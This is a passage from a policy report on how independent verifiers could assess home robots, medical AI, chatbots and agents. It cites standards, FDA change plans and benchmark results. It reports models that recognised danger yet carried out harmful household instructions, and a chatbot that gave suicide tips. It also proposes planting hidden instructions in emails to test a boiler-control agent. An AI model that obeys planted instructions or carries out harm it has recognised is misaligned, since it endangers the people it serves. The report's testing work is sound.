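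If six factory robots each ran for 2,000 hours a year and only just met performance level d (PL d), a force limiter would fail dangerously about once in 80 years. With 10,000 home robots running the same hours at the same performance level, there would be about 20 such failures a year.

### What changes when the robot comes home

ISO 10218 applies to workplaces where public access is barred or restricted and the people near the robot are working adults. DGUV's guide assumes trained operators, good lighting and no third person in the robot's area, and it calls for new measurements after a change of program. Factories can reasonably meet these conditions, but nearly all of them do not hold for a humanoid robot that takes spoken instructions in a home kitchen.

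A home robot's tasks aren't known in advance. A factory integrator can measure the few places where an arm on a fixed path might hit someone, but a home robot asked to clear the table may pick up a plate, a full kettle or a carving knife, and take a path nobody has tested. Each instruction in effect changes its program. A manufacturer could measure the worst case for each joint and forbid whole classes of object, which would make the robot safer but noticeably less useful.

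The workspace has no boundary either. An integrator can keep a robot arm below head height, but a toddler's head may be level with a humanoid's hand. The Mainz study included no children, so the table has no tested limits for them.

Stopping a robot can also be dangerous. Cutting the power is normally safe for a fixed arm, but a robot that balances on two legs may fall over. If a 60 kg humanoid's centre of mass drops by 0.8 metres, the fall releases about 470 joules, some 300 times what the chest could absorb in the example. Only part of that energy would go into a person underneath, but a small fraction would be enough to injure them. *The Future of Humanoid Standards*, Prather's presentation for the standards body ASTM, lists balance and untrained users among the risks that existing standards overlook.

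Conventional force limits are still worth having in a home, because a PL d limiter can stop the arm from pushing too hard regardless of the language model's output. However, a limiter can't prevent harm that takes little force, such as when the robot gently puts a bottle of pills beside a baby.

### Standards written to fill the gap

Several documents cover robots used outside factories, or AI in products generally. For ISO documents, the table gives the status ISO listed in June 2026.

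| Document | Status | Scope | What it offers as a pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 13482:2014 | Published | Personal care robots, up to 20 km/h | No pain or injury limit for impacts |
| ISO 13482, second edition | Final draft, awaiting approval | Service robots for personal and professional use | Required performance for safety functions (in the 2024 draft) |
| ISO 25785-1 | Committee draft | Balancing robots in industrial workplaces | Nothing final yet |
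| UL 3300 | Published | Service, communication, information, education and entertainment robots | Product requirements for fire, shock and injury |
| UL 3115 | Outline published in October 2025 | AI-based products | Certification requirements, currently checked on paper |

ISO 13482 is the closest match for a home robot. When it came out, ISO (2014) acknowledged that "no exhaustive and internationally recognized data" existed on pain or injury limits for impacts, and hoped that later editions might have figures for children, elderly people and pregnant women. Both the 2014 edition and the draft of the new edition (ISO, 2024) have a clause on autonomous decisions, where an assessor would look for requirements on a robot that misunderstands an instruction. The draft also makes its annex on the performance of safety functions mandatory.

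The draft would not have helped much in Tallinn, because it contains no requirements for robots in road traffic and leaves self-driving cargo carriers to a separate standard, IEC 63281-2-2. An IVO that verified a delivery robot against ISO 13482 alone could fail to check whether it stops at red lights.

ISO 25785-1 addresses robots falling over, but only in places closed to the public. ISO expressly excludes non-industrial environments and refers readers to ISO 13482 for those. Work began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, according to Novanta's *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built*, so publication is unlikely before mid-2028. A maker of home humanoids could use the standard's balance tests but couldn't claim to comply with it. ISO 25874, still an early working draft, covers requirements common to industrial robots and to service robots for people of any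 age or ability.

UL 3300 is more practical for an American IVO because it is an existing product standard for robots that people use at home and in shops. It is more useful for checking the ordinary hazards of an electrical machine than for judging whether the robot should carry out an instruction.

UL 3115 is about the AI, and the word "safety" in its title could mislead a buyer. It covers robustness, reliability, privacy, fairness and security as well as safety. UL Solutions published it as an outline of investigation, which it can update faster than a full standard. In UL Solutions' *Building Trust in AI* (2026), chief scientist Robert Slone said the company currently does these assessments "entirely through document review", without physical testing. Each certificate applies to one version and one use. UL Solutions says one certified product, a building-management platform, coordinates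 fire and life-safety signals. Reviewing the platform's documents can show that its maker controls changes to the software, but checking that a signal arrives still requires setting off a detector.

China may move faster, as a draft plan calls for at least 100 humanoid-robot standards by 2028, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026). *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (周 and 张, 2026) reports that on 2 December 2026 the industry ministry announced a consultation, open until 9 December, on plans for mandatory national standards, including separate ones for electrical and mechanical safety. These are proposals to write standards, so they don't yet contain limits that an IVO could use.

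### Fire, water and broken property

A robot can start a fire if its battery or wiring overheats, and electrical standards have well-established tests for this. It can also start a fire without malfunctioning, for example by putting a box of tissues on a lit burner, but most standards don't address this. *MADRA* (2025), a paper on planning for household robots, lists similar hazards, such as microwaving metal, heating a sealed container, using appliances near water and mixing cleaning products that react.

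The 2014 edition of ISO 13482 covers damage to property and domestic animals "where appropriate", but the 2024 draft limits its scope "primarily to human safety". An IVO whose task includes property damage would therefore have to add its own requirements, even after ISO publishes the new edition.

Overflowing water is a good hazard to test first because it is easy to stage. While a robot fills a bath, a tester could cut its network connection at 50 different moments and check that the robot or an automatic valve turns off the tap before the bath overflows. The same test works for a pan left on a burner. In both cases, a simple device such as a flood sensor or stove timer can protect the house without relying on the robot.

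### Compulsory assessment in the European Union

The EU's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) replaces the older Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. Manufacturers can assess most machines themselves, but an outside body, called a notified body, must assess the products listed in Part A of Annex I, even if the manufacturer follows a harmonized standard. The list includes safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure safety functions. It also includes machinery with such systems built in, although the notified body assesses only those systems.

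The requirement for an outside assessment therefore depends on whether machine learning performs a safety function, not on how much AI the robot contains. An assessment is compulsory if a camera model triggers the protective stop and keeps learning in use. These entries don't apply if a language model chooses the tasks while a conventional limiter controls the force, even though the model's choices may lead the robot to put a pan on the burner. It is debatable whether "self-evolving" includes a model that learned from data but no longer changes after sale, so a cautious manufacturer would ask a notified body before deciding that it doesn't.

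The regulation also requires the risk assessment to cover hazards that could arise as the machine's behaviour evolves, as far as the manufacturer can foresee them. A self-evolving control system must not take the machine beyond its defined task and movement space. For a warehouse truck, a verifier can test this with a map and a barrier. For a home humanoid, someone must first define the task, and "help around the house" is too vague to test. The assessor should also check that the regulation applies, since it leaves many household appliances to other EU product laws.

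### Do model-driven robots refuse dangerous instructions?

Force limits and most of these standards don't cover harmful tasks that a robot can do gently, so researchers have begun to test the models themselves. In SafeAgentBench, one of the first such test sets, the most cautious of eight systems refused only 10% of explicitly hazardous tasks, according to *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026).

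Chang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Jump In*, tested much newer models in 91 simulated household scenes where following the instruction would always cause harm. For example, "Close the microwave" is harmless unless a cat is in the way of the door. The models saw the scene through cameras and controlled a robot arm, and the simulator checked after every step whether the dangerous state had occurred. The researchers also asked the twelve general-purpose models, without giving them control of the robot, whether each instruction was risky. The table shows six of these twelve. In the remaining episodes, the robot failed at the task for some other reason.

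| Model | Called the instruction risky when asked | Refused while controlling the robot | Caused harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 88% | 72% | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93% | 72% | 26% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 89% | 57% | 39% |
| Grok 4.7 | 93% | 25% | 47% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 96% | 13% | 63% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 93% | 3% | 3% |

GPT-6 Luna identified nearly every danger when asked but still caused harm in most episodes, so a written safety quiz would have led a verifier to the wrong conclusion. In about half of all harmful episodes, the model's notes never mentioned the hazard or the victim. Reminding the twelve models that the people and animals were living beings cut the overall rate of harm from 37% to 30%, which is still far too high.

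Qwen3-VL-235B looks safest only because it could rarely do the tasks. The same is true of vision-language-action models, which turn images and instructions directly into arm movements. One of them, π0.5, caused harm in 19% of episodes, and in 35% after the researchers trained it on harmless examples of similar tasks. An IVO should therefore never accept a low harm rate unless the completion rate on safe tasks is reported with it. Chang and colleagues included 12 safe scenes to measure that completion rate.

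The models did worst with poisoning, causing harm in 61% of episodes, typically by putting medicine or a cleaning product near food or within a child's reach. They refused only 19% of the instructions that would damage property.

The researchers chose scenes in which every instruction was dangerous, so these percentages aren't accident rates. A family might give one such instruction a month or one a year. At one a month, a robot with Gemini 4 Argon's harm rate would create a dangerous situation about three times a year. Nobody has good data on how often families give such instructions, which is the number that matters most for judging acceptable risk.

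The simulator also didn't model heat, fire, liquids or breakage. It could detect a tissue box on a lit burner, but not whether the box caught fire, and it couldn't represent a flood. Every hazard was visible from the start, so the test doesn't show what a robot does if a child walks in halfway through. None of the hazardous tasks could be completed safely, so the test leaves out the more common problem of doing a reasonable job carefully, such as carrying hot soup past a toddler. The researchers set the models to low reasoning effort where they could, and the models might do better at higher settings.

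Even if a model had caused no harm in its 273 hazardous episodes, its true rate of harm in such scenes could be 1% or more, because the episodes were rewordings of only 91 scenes. An IVO would need many more scenes, including some that the manufacturer had never seen. It would also need to run a smaller set on a real robot, with a working stove and a dummy in place of the baby. Chang and colleagues plan a real-robot version with stand-in victims. An earlier test set, RoboHarm, used a real robot, but for only five tasks.

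## Medical devices, and verifying a system that changes after approval

Software that reads medical scans harms patients when it leads a doctor to treat them too late or for the wrong condition, so limits on physical force are no use for verifying it. Manufacturers manage such risks under ISO 14971, which sets no limit on harm but gives an auditor plenty to check. American regulators can also approve some changes to a device in advance. Other kinds of AI need something similar, because companies update them so often.

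### How ISO 14971 works

Jos van Vroonhoven, in *Risk management for medical devices and the new ISO 14971*, described the process shortly before the current edition came out in 2019. Van Vroonhoven led the working group responsible for the standard. The manufacturer goes through roughly these steps:

1. Senior managers write a policy for deciding which risks are acceptable. The manufacturer uses it to set criteria for the device and records them in a plan.
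2. The team writes down the device's intended use and foreseeable misuse, then lists the hazards and the events through which each could hurt someone.
3. It estimates how severe each harm would be and how likely. It can split the likelihood into P1, the chance that a dangerous situation arises, and P2, the chance that the situation leads to harm, and multiply the two.
4. If a risk exceeds the criteria, the team reduces it, preferably by changing the design. It then estimates the risk again and checks that the change hasn't created new risks.
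5. If the risk is still too high and the team can't practicably reduce it further, the manufacturer may weigh it against the device's benefit. It also weighs all the remaining risks together against the benefit.
6. After the device goes on sale, the manufacturer actively collects information about it. It reopens the assessment if, for example, a new hazard appears or safer technology becomes available.

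If the risks outweigh the benefit, the manufacturer must change the device, restrict its use or abandon it.

ISO 14971 doesn't specify an acceptable level of risk, a point Cristal Standards' *Understanding the Importance of ISO 14971* (2011) made about an earlier edition. Johner Institute, a consultancy, gives examples of rules a manufacturer might adopt, including one that no device may carry a risk of death. A company with that rule couldn't sell software for detecting strokes, because a missed stroke can kill.

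### Missed strokes per 10,000 scans

Suppose a hospital uses software that checks brain scans and moves suspected strokes to the top of the radiologist's list. The radiologist still reads every scan. All the figures in this example are assumptions:

- 5% of scans show a stroke, so 10,000 scans include 500 strokes.
- The software has a sensitivity of 90%, meaning that it flags 90% of strokes. It also wrongly flags 10% of the other scans.
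- Scans used to wait an hour for the radiologist. Flagged scans now wait ten minutes.
- Each ten minutes of delay leaves one more stroke patient in 100 with a lasting disability.

The software misses 50 strokes and raises 950 false alarms. P1, the chance that a given scan is a missed stroke, is therefore 0.5%. The 1,400 flagged scans are read first, so everyone else waits about eight minutes longer, which makes P2 about 0.8%. Multiplying the two gives 0.4 extra disabilities per 10,000 scans. The other 450 stroke patients get a diagnosis 50 minutes sooner, which spares 22 or 23 of them a disability.

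The benefit is more than 50 times the harm. But if the manufacturer's own criterion is one disability per 50,000 scans, the manufacturer can't rely on that comparison until it has looked for ways to reduce the risk. One obvious way is to make the software more sensitive, though this would also cause more false alarms.

| Per 10,000 scans | Original setting | More sensitive setting |
|---|---|---|
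| Strokes flagged | 450 | 475 |
| Strokes missed | 50 | 25 |
| False alarms | 950 | 1,900 |
| Extra wait for unflagged scans | 8 minutes | 16 minutes |
| Disabilities prevented | 22.5 | 23.8 |
| Disabilities caused | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The new setting halves the number of missed strokes, but each patient whose stroke is still missed waits twice as long, so the harm stays about the same. Patients with other emergencies also wait longer. The manufacturer would do better to look for another precaution, such as a maximum waiting time for any scan.

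The judgment changes if the hospital lets the software clear scans that no radiologist then reads. If half of the 50 patients with missed strokes end up disabled, the software harms 25 people and helps 22 or 23, even though its sensitivity is still 90%. A certificate should therefore state that a radiologist reads every scan.

It should also state the assumed share of scans that show a stroke. At a clinic where that share is 1%, the same software would seem much better because it misses only ten strokes per 10,000 scans, but only one flag in 12 marks a real stroke, so staff may stop taking the flags seriously.

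### What an auditor can check without a universal limit

An auditor can check whether the manufacturer set its criteria before it saw the test results, even without a universal limit. The auditor can also pick a hazard from the risk file and trace it to the manufacturer's risk estimate, its precautions and the evidence that they work. If the file has no entry for a radiologist who trusts the software too much, the manufacturer has left out an obvious hazard.

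The auditor can then check the numbers. If the 90% comes from a test in which the software flagged 180 of 200 strokes, the true sensitivity could easily be from 85% to 93%. At 85%, the software would miss 75 strokes per 10,000 scans instead of 50.

Suppose ten minutes of delay disables one patient in 1,000 instead of one in 100. If a radiologist reads every scan, the benefit and the harm both fall to a tenth, so the software still looks worthwhile. If nobody reads the unflagged scans, the benefit falls to about two patients while the harm stays at 25.

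The manufacturer still chooses the criteria, as under NIST's framework, but with less freedom. According to van Vroonhoven, it must base them on relevant international standards and the regulations where it plans to sell the device, and take account of the state of the art and stakeholders' concerns. If competing products flag 95% of strokes, a company will have trouble defending a minimum of 85%. This constraint is much weaker for a new kind of product with no competitors, so an IVO should set the minimum itself.

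### IEC 62304 and the guidance on machine learning

IEC 62304 covers how developers plan, specify, test and maintain medical software. It requires more work for software that could contribute to death or serious injury (class C) than for software that can't cause unacceptable harm (class A). For an IVO, the most useful requirements are that the developer know exactly which software is in each release, including components from other companies, and investigate the problems users report. But a company could meet all these requirements with a model that misses half of all strokes, because the standard doesn't set a minimum accuracy.

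AAMI 34971, a guide from the American medical-technology association AAMI and the British standards body BSI, covers what is different about machine learning. BSI's *Application of BS EN ISO 14971 to machine learning in artificial intelligence* (2023) describes a model that learned to tell wolves from huskies by detecting snow in the background. Similarly, a stroke model might learn to recognize the portable scanner that a hospital uses for its sickest patients. It would do well in tests at that hospital but badly elsewhere.

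The guide adds no requirements to ISO 14971, and BSI warns users not to quote it as a specification. It still has some official standing because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recognized the 2022 report it is based on, according to AAMI (2023).

An international successor, ISO/TS 24971-2, came out in June 2026. In the final draft, ISO (2026) advised manufacturers to set acceptance criteria for the model before development, since test results could otherwise influence the choice of criteria. In *Medical device manufacturers working with machine learning finally have an ISO-level companion* (2026), NSF praises the document's table of hazards and its attention to the period after sale. Where a model's later performance affects safety, manufacturers should now plan when to retrain it, how often to check for changes in performance, and when to return to an earlier version. NSF notes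 that the document contains no thresholds for any of this.

According to ISO (2026), the specification does not apply to devices that use large language models or generative AI. NSF calls this exclusion "conceptually leaky". For example, it seems to exclude a language model that can answer only "stroke" or "no stroke", even though a tester could check its answers the same way as any other model's.

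### Approving changes in advance

A rule that any change voids a system's verification would be easy to enforce, but it would give companies a reason to delay fixing faults. In December 2022, Congress gave the FDA another option, the predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer submits the plan with its application to sell the device. If the FDA authorizes both, the manufacturer can later make the planned changes without applying again.

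FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides the plan into three parts, which FDA (2025) kept when it reissued the guidance:

- The description of modifications lists a small number of specific changes. It explains how often they will happen, whether the software will install them automatically, and whether every hospital will get the same version.
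- The modification protocol explains, for each change, how the manufacturer will manage data, retrain the model, test it and release the update. It includes the pass marks.
- The impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of the changes, and how the manufacturer will control the risks.

The table applies the guidance to the stroke software. The FDA decides case by case, so these are likely outcomes.

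| Change | Can the plan cover it? |
|---|---|
| Retraining the model on more scans of the same type | Yes |
| Accepting scans from another company's scanner | Yes |
| Improving performance for an age group already covered, using new data | Possibly |
| Detecting brain tumours as well as strokes | No, because this is a new intended use |
| Releasing a retrained model that failed its test | No |
| Lowering the pass mark | No, because this changes the plan itself |

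If a manufacturer departs from its plan, the law generally treats the device as adulterated and misbranded, and the FDA can take enforcement action, including seizure.

Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a lung-scarring disease, has gone through such an update. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* explains that the new version had to meet the same targets as the original for sensitivity and for specificity, the share of people without the disease whom the software correctly clears. The developers tested the new version only on patients whose data they had not used for training. They also checked that it did no worse than the previous version for particular groups of patients.

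Keeping the original targets prevents a gradual decline. If each update only had to come within one percentage point of the previous version, ten updates could lower the stroke software's sensitivity from 90% to 80%.

Of the 168 devices with machine learning that the FDA authorized in 2024, 28 (17%) had such a plan, according to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*. More than half of the 28 were in radiology.

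### What recalls reveal about the evidence

A change plan keeps a device about as good as it was when the FDA authorized it, so the original evidence matters a great deal, but it is often limited. Manufacturers had reported clinical performance studies for only half of AI devices at authorization, according to *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*. Most of these studies analyzed existing data, and only 2% involved randomized trials.

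Most AI devices reach the market through the FDA's 510(k) route. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* points out that this route only requires the manufacturer to show that its product is substantially equivalent to an existing one, which may have little evidence behind it. An IVO therefore shouldn't treat FDA clearance as proof that a device helps patients.

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) found that 60 of 950 AI devices had been recalled, 182 times in total. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the figure for 510(k) devices in general. Diagnostic or measurement errors accounted for 109 of the 182 recalls. Devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7).

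*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found a weaker link between lacking a clinical study and being recalled. Manufacturers had recalled 7.8% of the devices without a clinical study and 2.6% of those with one. Some of that gap reflects other differences between the devices. After adjusting for these, Ren and colleagues estimated that a typical radiology device with no reported safety problems had a 4.9% chance of recall within a year without a study and 3.7% with one. The uncertainty ranges for the two estimates overlap almost entirely.

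Many of the recalls may also have had little to do with AI. Of the 43 recalled devices, 29 combined software with hardware, which can fail in ordinary ways. Manufacturers recalled 12% of all products that combined the two, but only 2% of standalone software.

Ren and colleagues also searched an American database of adverse-event reports and the safety notices that manufacturers issued in 18 European countries. Of the 16 devices that appeared in both sources, 8 were recalled, compared with 22 of the 826 that appeared in neither. The link is partly circular, because manufacturers often use safety notices to announce that they are correcting a device, so the two sources are weaker warning signs than these figures suggest. The most common problems among recalled devices concerned how people used them. An IVO should therefore test the software on stored scans and also watch doctors use it.

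More than 90% of the devices had no matching report or notice, but they may still have harmed people. If software fails to flag a stroke and the patient gets worse, the hospital may blame the delay on a busy night and never report the software.

### Which changes should end a verification

An IVO can use the same approach for other AI systems by asking the company to submit a change plan with its application. The plan should cover the model, its data, its instructions and its operating conditions, since a change to any of these can make a system more dangerous. For a delivery robot, it might look like this:

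| What changes | Allowed if the robot passes the agreed tests | Ends the verification |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Retraining the model that recognizes traffic signals | Giving one new model control of both signals and steering |
| Data | Adding night-time pictures from the same city | Replacing the camera with a type that the plan doesn't cover |
| Instructions | Making the robot wait longer before it crosses | Letting it cross when it can't read the signal |
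| Operating conditions | Adding streets with the same kind of crossing | Moving to a city with trams |

Changes to instructions are the easiest to overlook because the model stays the same. If the maker of the stroke software tells hospitals that nobody needs to read unflagged scans, the original verification no longer applies, even though the code has not changed. For a robot that runs on a language model, the instructions include the standing text the company gives the model before any user speaks to it.

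The company should record every change, including those it considers minor, and the IVO should check a sample, because otherwise the company alone decides which changes the IVO sees.

### Monitoring and suspension

A device's performance can also get worse when the company changes nothing. The FDA's 2025 draft guidance on AI devices discusses monitoring for this kind of decline, according to *From Bench to Bedside*. For example, a hospital that uses software to flag suspected strokes might install a new scanner that produces slightly darker images. It can take weeks to learn which patients really had strokes, but the hospital can count flags every day. If the software normally flags 14% of scans and the figure drops to 9%, somebody should investigate straight away.

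For the delivery robots, the IVO can use the limit of one red-light entry per million crossings to calculate a trigger for action. A fleet that makes 600,000 crossings a month and just meets this limit will average 0.6 entries a month, and will have four or more in a month only about once in 25 years. If the true rate rises to ten times the limit, the chance of at least four entries in a month is about 85%. Four entries in a month would therefore be a sensible trigger for suspension, and three for an investigation.

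The IVO should also suspend a verification if:

- the company releases an update that the plan doesn't cover or that failed its tests;
- the company uses the system outside its operating conditions;
- logs are missing, or the company won't hand them over;
- the system causes a serious injury that nobody can yet explain.

The plan also needs to specify what happens during a suspension. The stroke software is easy to switch off, because radiologists can go back to reading scans in order of arrival. A robot company could return to the last version that passed, if it kept a copy and that version doesn't have the same fault.

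### Correction and revocation in Virginia's original bill

As introduced, Virginia's SB 384 had some similar provisions. It would have required each IVO to have procedures for ordering corrective action and confirming that the company carried it out. An IVO would have had to revoke a verification if the company failed to meet the IVO's requirements for reducing risk, cooperate with monitoring, follow its own governance policies or make the corrections.

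The bill was stricter than the FDA's guidance in one respect, because a breach of a governance policy was enough for revocation even if the system was safe. It was more lenient about updates. Companies would have had to disclose risks that resulted from modifying a verified system, but they wouldn't have needed the IVO's approval before releasing the update. A company that didn't test its update might find no risks and so have nothing to disclose. An IVO could have prevented this by requiring a change plan.

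SB 384 also had no explicit provision for temporary suspension, so an IVO investigating an unexplained injury might have had to either order a correction before it knew the cause or leave the verification in force. The IVO would have listed the systems it had verified in an annual report, so a city checking that report could have relied on a verification that had ended months earlier. A public register that the IVO updates on the day of any suspension would be much more useful.

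### Updates every few weeks

The FDA doesn't rule out frequent updates, and it will consider plans for models that change continuously. Suppose the maker of the stroke software releases a new version every two weeks, or 26 a year. A computer can run a few thousand stored scans through each version overnight, so testing time isn't the main obstacle.

A bigger problem is that weak versions sometimes pass by luck. If the pass mark is 450 of 500 test strokes, a version that flags only 88% of strokes has about a 10% chance of passing. If all 26 versions were that weak, there would be a more than 90% chance that at least one passed. The company could also adjust its model, even unintentionally, to suit scans it has seen the model fail on. An IVO can deal with these problems by keeping the test scans secret, replacing some of them regularly and limiting the number of retries.

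Testing on stored scans works well because the software has a narrow task and doctors can establish the right answer. Rare failures on the street are harder to test for, since each new version starts with little evidence of its own. If a company tries an update on ten robots for two weeks, the robots make 2,800 crossings. This trial has a 94% chance of exposing a version that enters a crossing on red once in 1,000 crossings, but only a 3% chance if the rate is once in 100,000.

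The company can avoid much of this work by leaving the safety function unchanged in most updates. It could update the robot's route planning every two weeks and the signal-recognition model once a year. The IVO would then have to confirm that the route planner can't override a decision to stop, and that the new routes stay within the robot's operating conditions.

None of this helps much if the company can't describe its updates in advance. "A new model that is better at most things" is not the kind of specific change the FDA has in mind, and such a change could affect everything a household robot does. In the simulated household tests, GPT-6 Luna caused harm much more often than GPT-6 Astra, although both are GPT-6 models. An IVO should therefore name the exact model on the certificate and treat any replacement as a new system. A company that wants to replace the model every few weeks would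 have to either pay for a full assessment each time or keep each model longer.

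## Chatbots, general-purpose models and agents

People use the same general-purpose model to fill in tax forms, ask about chest pain and run the heating in a block of flats, whereas software that flags strokes does only that, and doctors can later establish whether it was right. Several benchmarks now exist for general-purpose models and for the chatbots and agents that companies build from them, but most either ignore ordinary injuries or let the company decide how many are acceptable.

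### Why product standards don't transfer easily

Under ISO 12100, a machine's designer defines its uses, users and surroundings, but a chatbot's developer can't usefully do the same. The developer can exclude medical advice in the terms of service, but people will still ask about drug doses, and Guide 51 requires attention to foreseeable misuse. The Center for Democracy and Technology adds that it is hard to predict how people will use AI in different settings, and that experts disagree about which risks matter most.

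Harm from a chatbot also usually depends on what people do with its answers. Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous dose in one answer out of 10,000, and one in 50 of the people who get that answer takes the dose. A million questions about doses a month would then lead to 100 dangerous answers and two poisonings. A laboratory can measure how often the chatbot gives a dangerous dose, but it can't ethically measure how often people take it. That rate also changes with the chatbot's tone, so a new version that sounds more confident could lead to more poisonings without making any more mistakes.

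Finally, the company that trains the model often doesn't build the product. A pharmacy chain might put another company's model in its app, with its own instructions and its own list of medicines. The model developer's tests don't cover those instructions, and the pharmacy may know little about those tests. An IVO should therefore verify the app as customers use it, and treat the model developer's results as supporting evidence.

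### What a verifier would have to show for a user in crisis

*California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that Adam Raine, a California teenager, died by suicide in 2025 after getting tips from ChatGPT. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2025) estimates that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. At that rate, a chatbot with 10 million weekly users would have 15,000 users in such conversations each week. If it replied badly to 1% of them, 150 people would get a bad reply, and nobody knows how many would come to harm because of it.

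To claim that the chatbot doesn't encourage self-harm, a verifier would need evidence that:

1. the chatbot recognizes a crisis, including one that the user mentions only indirectly;
2. it gives no encouragement or practical help, and directs the user to people who can help;
3. it still does both late in a long conversation, when the user has argued with it or it has remembered earlier chats;
4. the crisis service it recommends exists in the user's country and answers;
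5. the company checks samples of real conversations and counts the failures.

Detecting suicide risk is harder than it looks. Hanson's *Mandating "Evidence-Based" Suicide Detection in Chatbots* describes a test in which a user wondered about death without mentioning a method or a time. The model treated this as a philosophical question and offered no crisis resources.

A company could detect nearly everyone in crisis by treating any mention of death as an emergency, so the verifier also has to count false alarms. Suppose a detector catches 95% of the 15,000 people in crisis and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It flags about 114,000 people, of whom only one in eight is in crisis. This is tolerable if the company only adds a phone number to the end of its reply, but it would be a serious problem if the company called the police each time.

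### What a verifier would have to show for an agent that runs a boiler

An agent is a model that acts through other software instead of only answering questions. Suppose a property company lets one control the hot water in a block of flats to reduce energy bills. Water at 60°C can cause a serious burn in about five seconds, but Legionella bacteria can grow if the storage tank is much cooler than that. The agent could therefore injure tenants by setting the temperature too high or too low.

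The verifier can list every command the agent can send, then check whether something outside the agent limits the dangerous ones. In a hot-water system, a thermostatic valve near each tap can mix in cold water to prevent scalding, and a simple controller can keep the tank from cooling below 60°C. To test both, the verifier can replace the agent with a program that sends the worst possible commands, then measure the temperature at the tap and in the tank.

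The valve and the controller don't cover every risk. The agent might, for example, dismiss a leak alarm as a faulty sensor and let a flat flood. It might also obey someone it shouldn't. If it reads tenants' emails, the verifier should hide instructions in some of them, such as an order to switch off the leak alarm, and count how often the agent complies. The caretaker also needs a switch that returns the boiler to its ordinary controls.

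Most of this is conventional engineering, and much of it works even if the model is unreliable. A conversation with somebody in crisis has no equivalent of the mixing valve. The closest thing is a second model that blocks dangerous replies, but it may misread the same indirect statement the first one did.

### Frameworks that developers write for themselves

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, applies most of its duties to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework". According to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the framework describes how the developer sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, applies precautions, uses outside assessors and responds to incidents.

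The developer chooses what to measure and where to set the thresholds. For instance, it might decide to add safeguards once a model gives a novice substantial help with a biological weapon, and it would also decide what "substantial" means. A pass means that the developer has a framework, follows it and doesn't make materially false statements about it. The framework probably won't cover the harms to the user in crisis or the scalded tenant, because SB 53 requires it to cover only catastrophic risks.

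The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but signatories can use it to show that they meet the AI Act's requirements. Its safety chapter applies to the most capable models and names four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Developers write their own criteria for accepting each risk but have to justify them to the EU's AI Office, which can challenge them. This makes a very lenient threshold harder to defend than it is under California's rules. Following the Code doesn't create a legal presumption of conformity, as following a harmonized standard would.

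The Code could also have influence in America. SB 3444, a bill in the Illinois General Assembly, would treat a developer with a suitable safety protocol as compliant if it agreed to be bound by the Code's safety requirements. An IVO shouldn't copy this provision, because agreeing to be bound by a requirement is not evidence of meeting it.

### The AILuminate test set

AILuminate, from the industry and academic consortium MLCommons, is much closer to a product test. A tester sends the chatbot a large set of prompts, and models that MLCommons trained as graders count the replies that break the benchmark's rules. *AILuminate* (2025) describes 12 hazard categories, grouped as physical, nonphysical and contextual. The physical group includes suicide and self-harm.

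MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* grades systems by comparing them with other models. The reference combines the results of the two safest open-weight models with fewer than 15 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. A system is "Poor" if it breaks the rules more than three times as often as the reference, and "Fair" if it does so more than one and a half times as often.

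Suppose the reference breaks the rules on 2% of prompts. A chatbot that breaks them on 2.5% would get a "Good". If MLCommons later replaced the reference with one that failed on 1%, the same chatbot would drop to "Fair", even though it was no more dangerous. A pass therefore means that the chatbot performs comparably to a particular pair of models. To use AILuminate for verification, an IVO should ask for the percentage in each physical category and set its own limit.

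Each test also consists of one prompt and one reply. This format covers the first message from the user in crisis but not the fortieth, when the chatbot may have spent hours agreeing with everything the user wrote. It can't test the boiler agent at all, because the agent's commands matter more than its words. Several leading models were rated "Good" or "Very Good" under normal use, but every model tested did worse against prompts designed to get around its safeguards, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

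### The AIUC-1 standard for agents

AIUC-1 comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that also arranges insurance for AI agents. Its requirements cover data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society. An outside auditor reviews a company's controls, and outside testers regularly try to make the agent produce harmful output or misuse the software it can access. The software misuse tests are the relevant ones for the boiler, because the tester can check whether a hidden instruction in an email leads to a dangerous command.

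The company being certified defines its own categories of harm and how serious each one is, and the standard sets no maximum injury rate. A pass means that the controls exist and the agent has been through the tests. Repeated testing suits products that change every few weeks, which is an advantage over ISO/IEC 42001.

The link to insurance gives insurers a financial reason to care about the results, because they lose money when a certified agent causes damage they cover, such as flooding a building. This incentive is weaker for harms that rarely lead to a claim. The organization that writes the standard benefits when more companies pass it, so an IVO should look at the test results as well as the certificate.

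### Laws on companion chatbots

California's SB 243 is the only candidate here written specifically to address self-harm. It took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship. According to *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026), this probably includes some general-purpose chatbots as well as those sold as companions.

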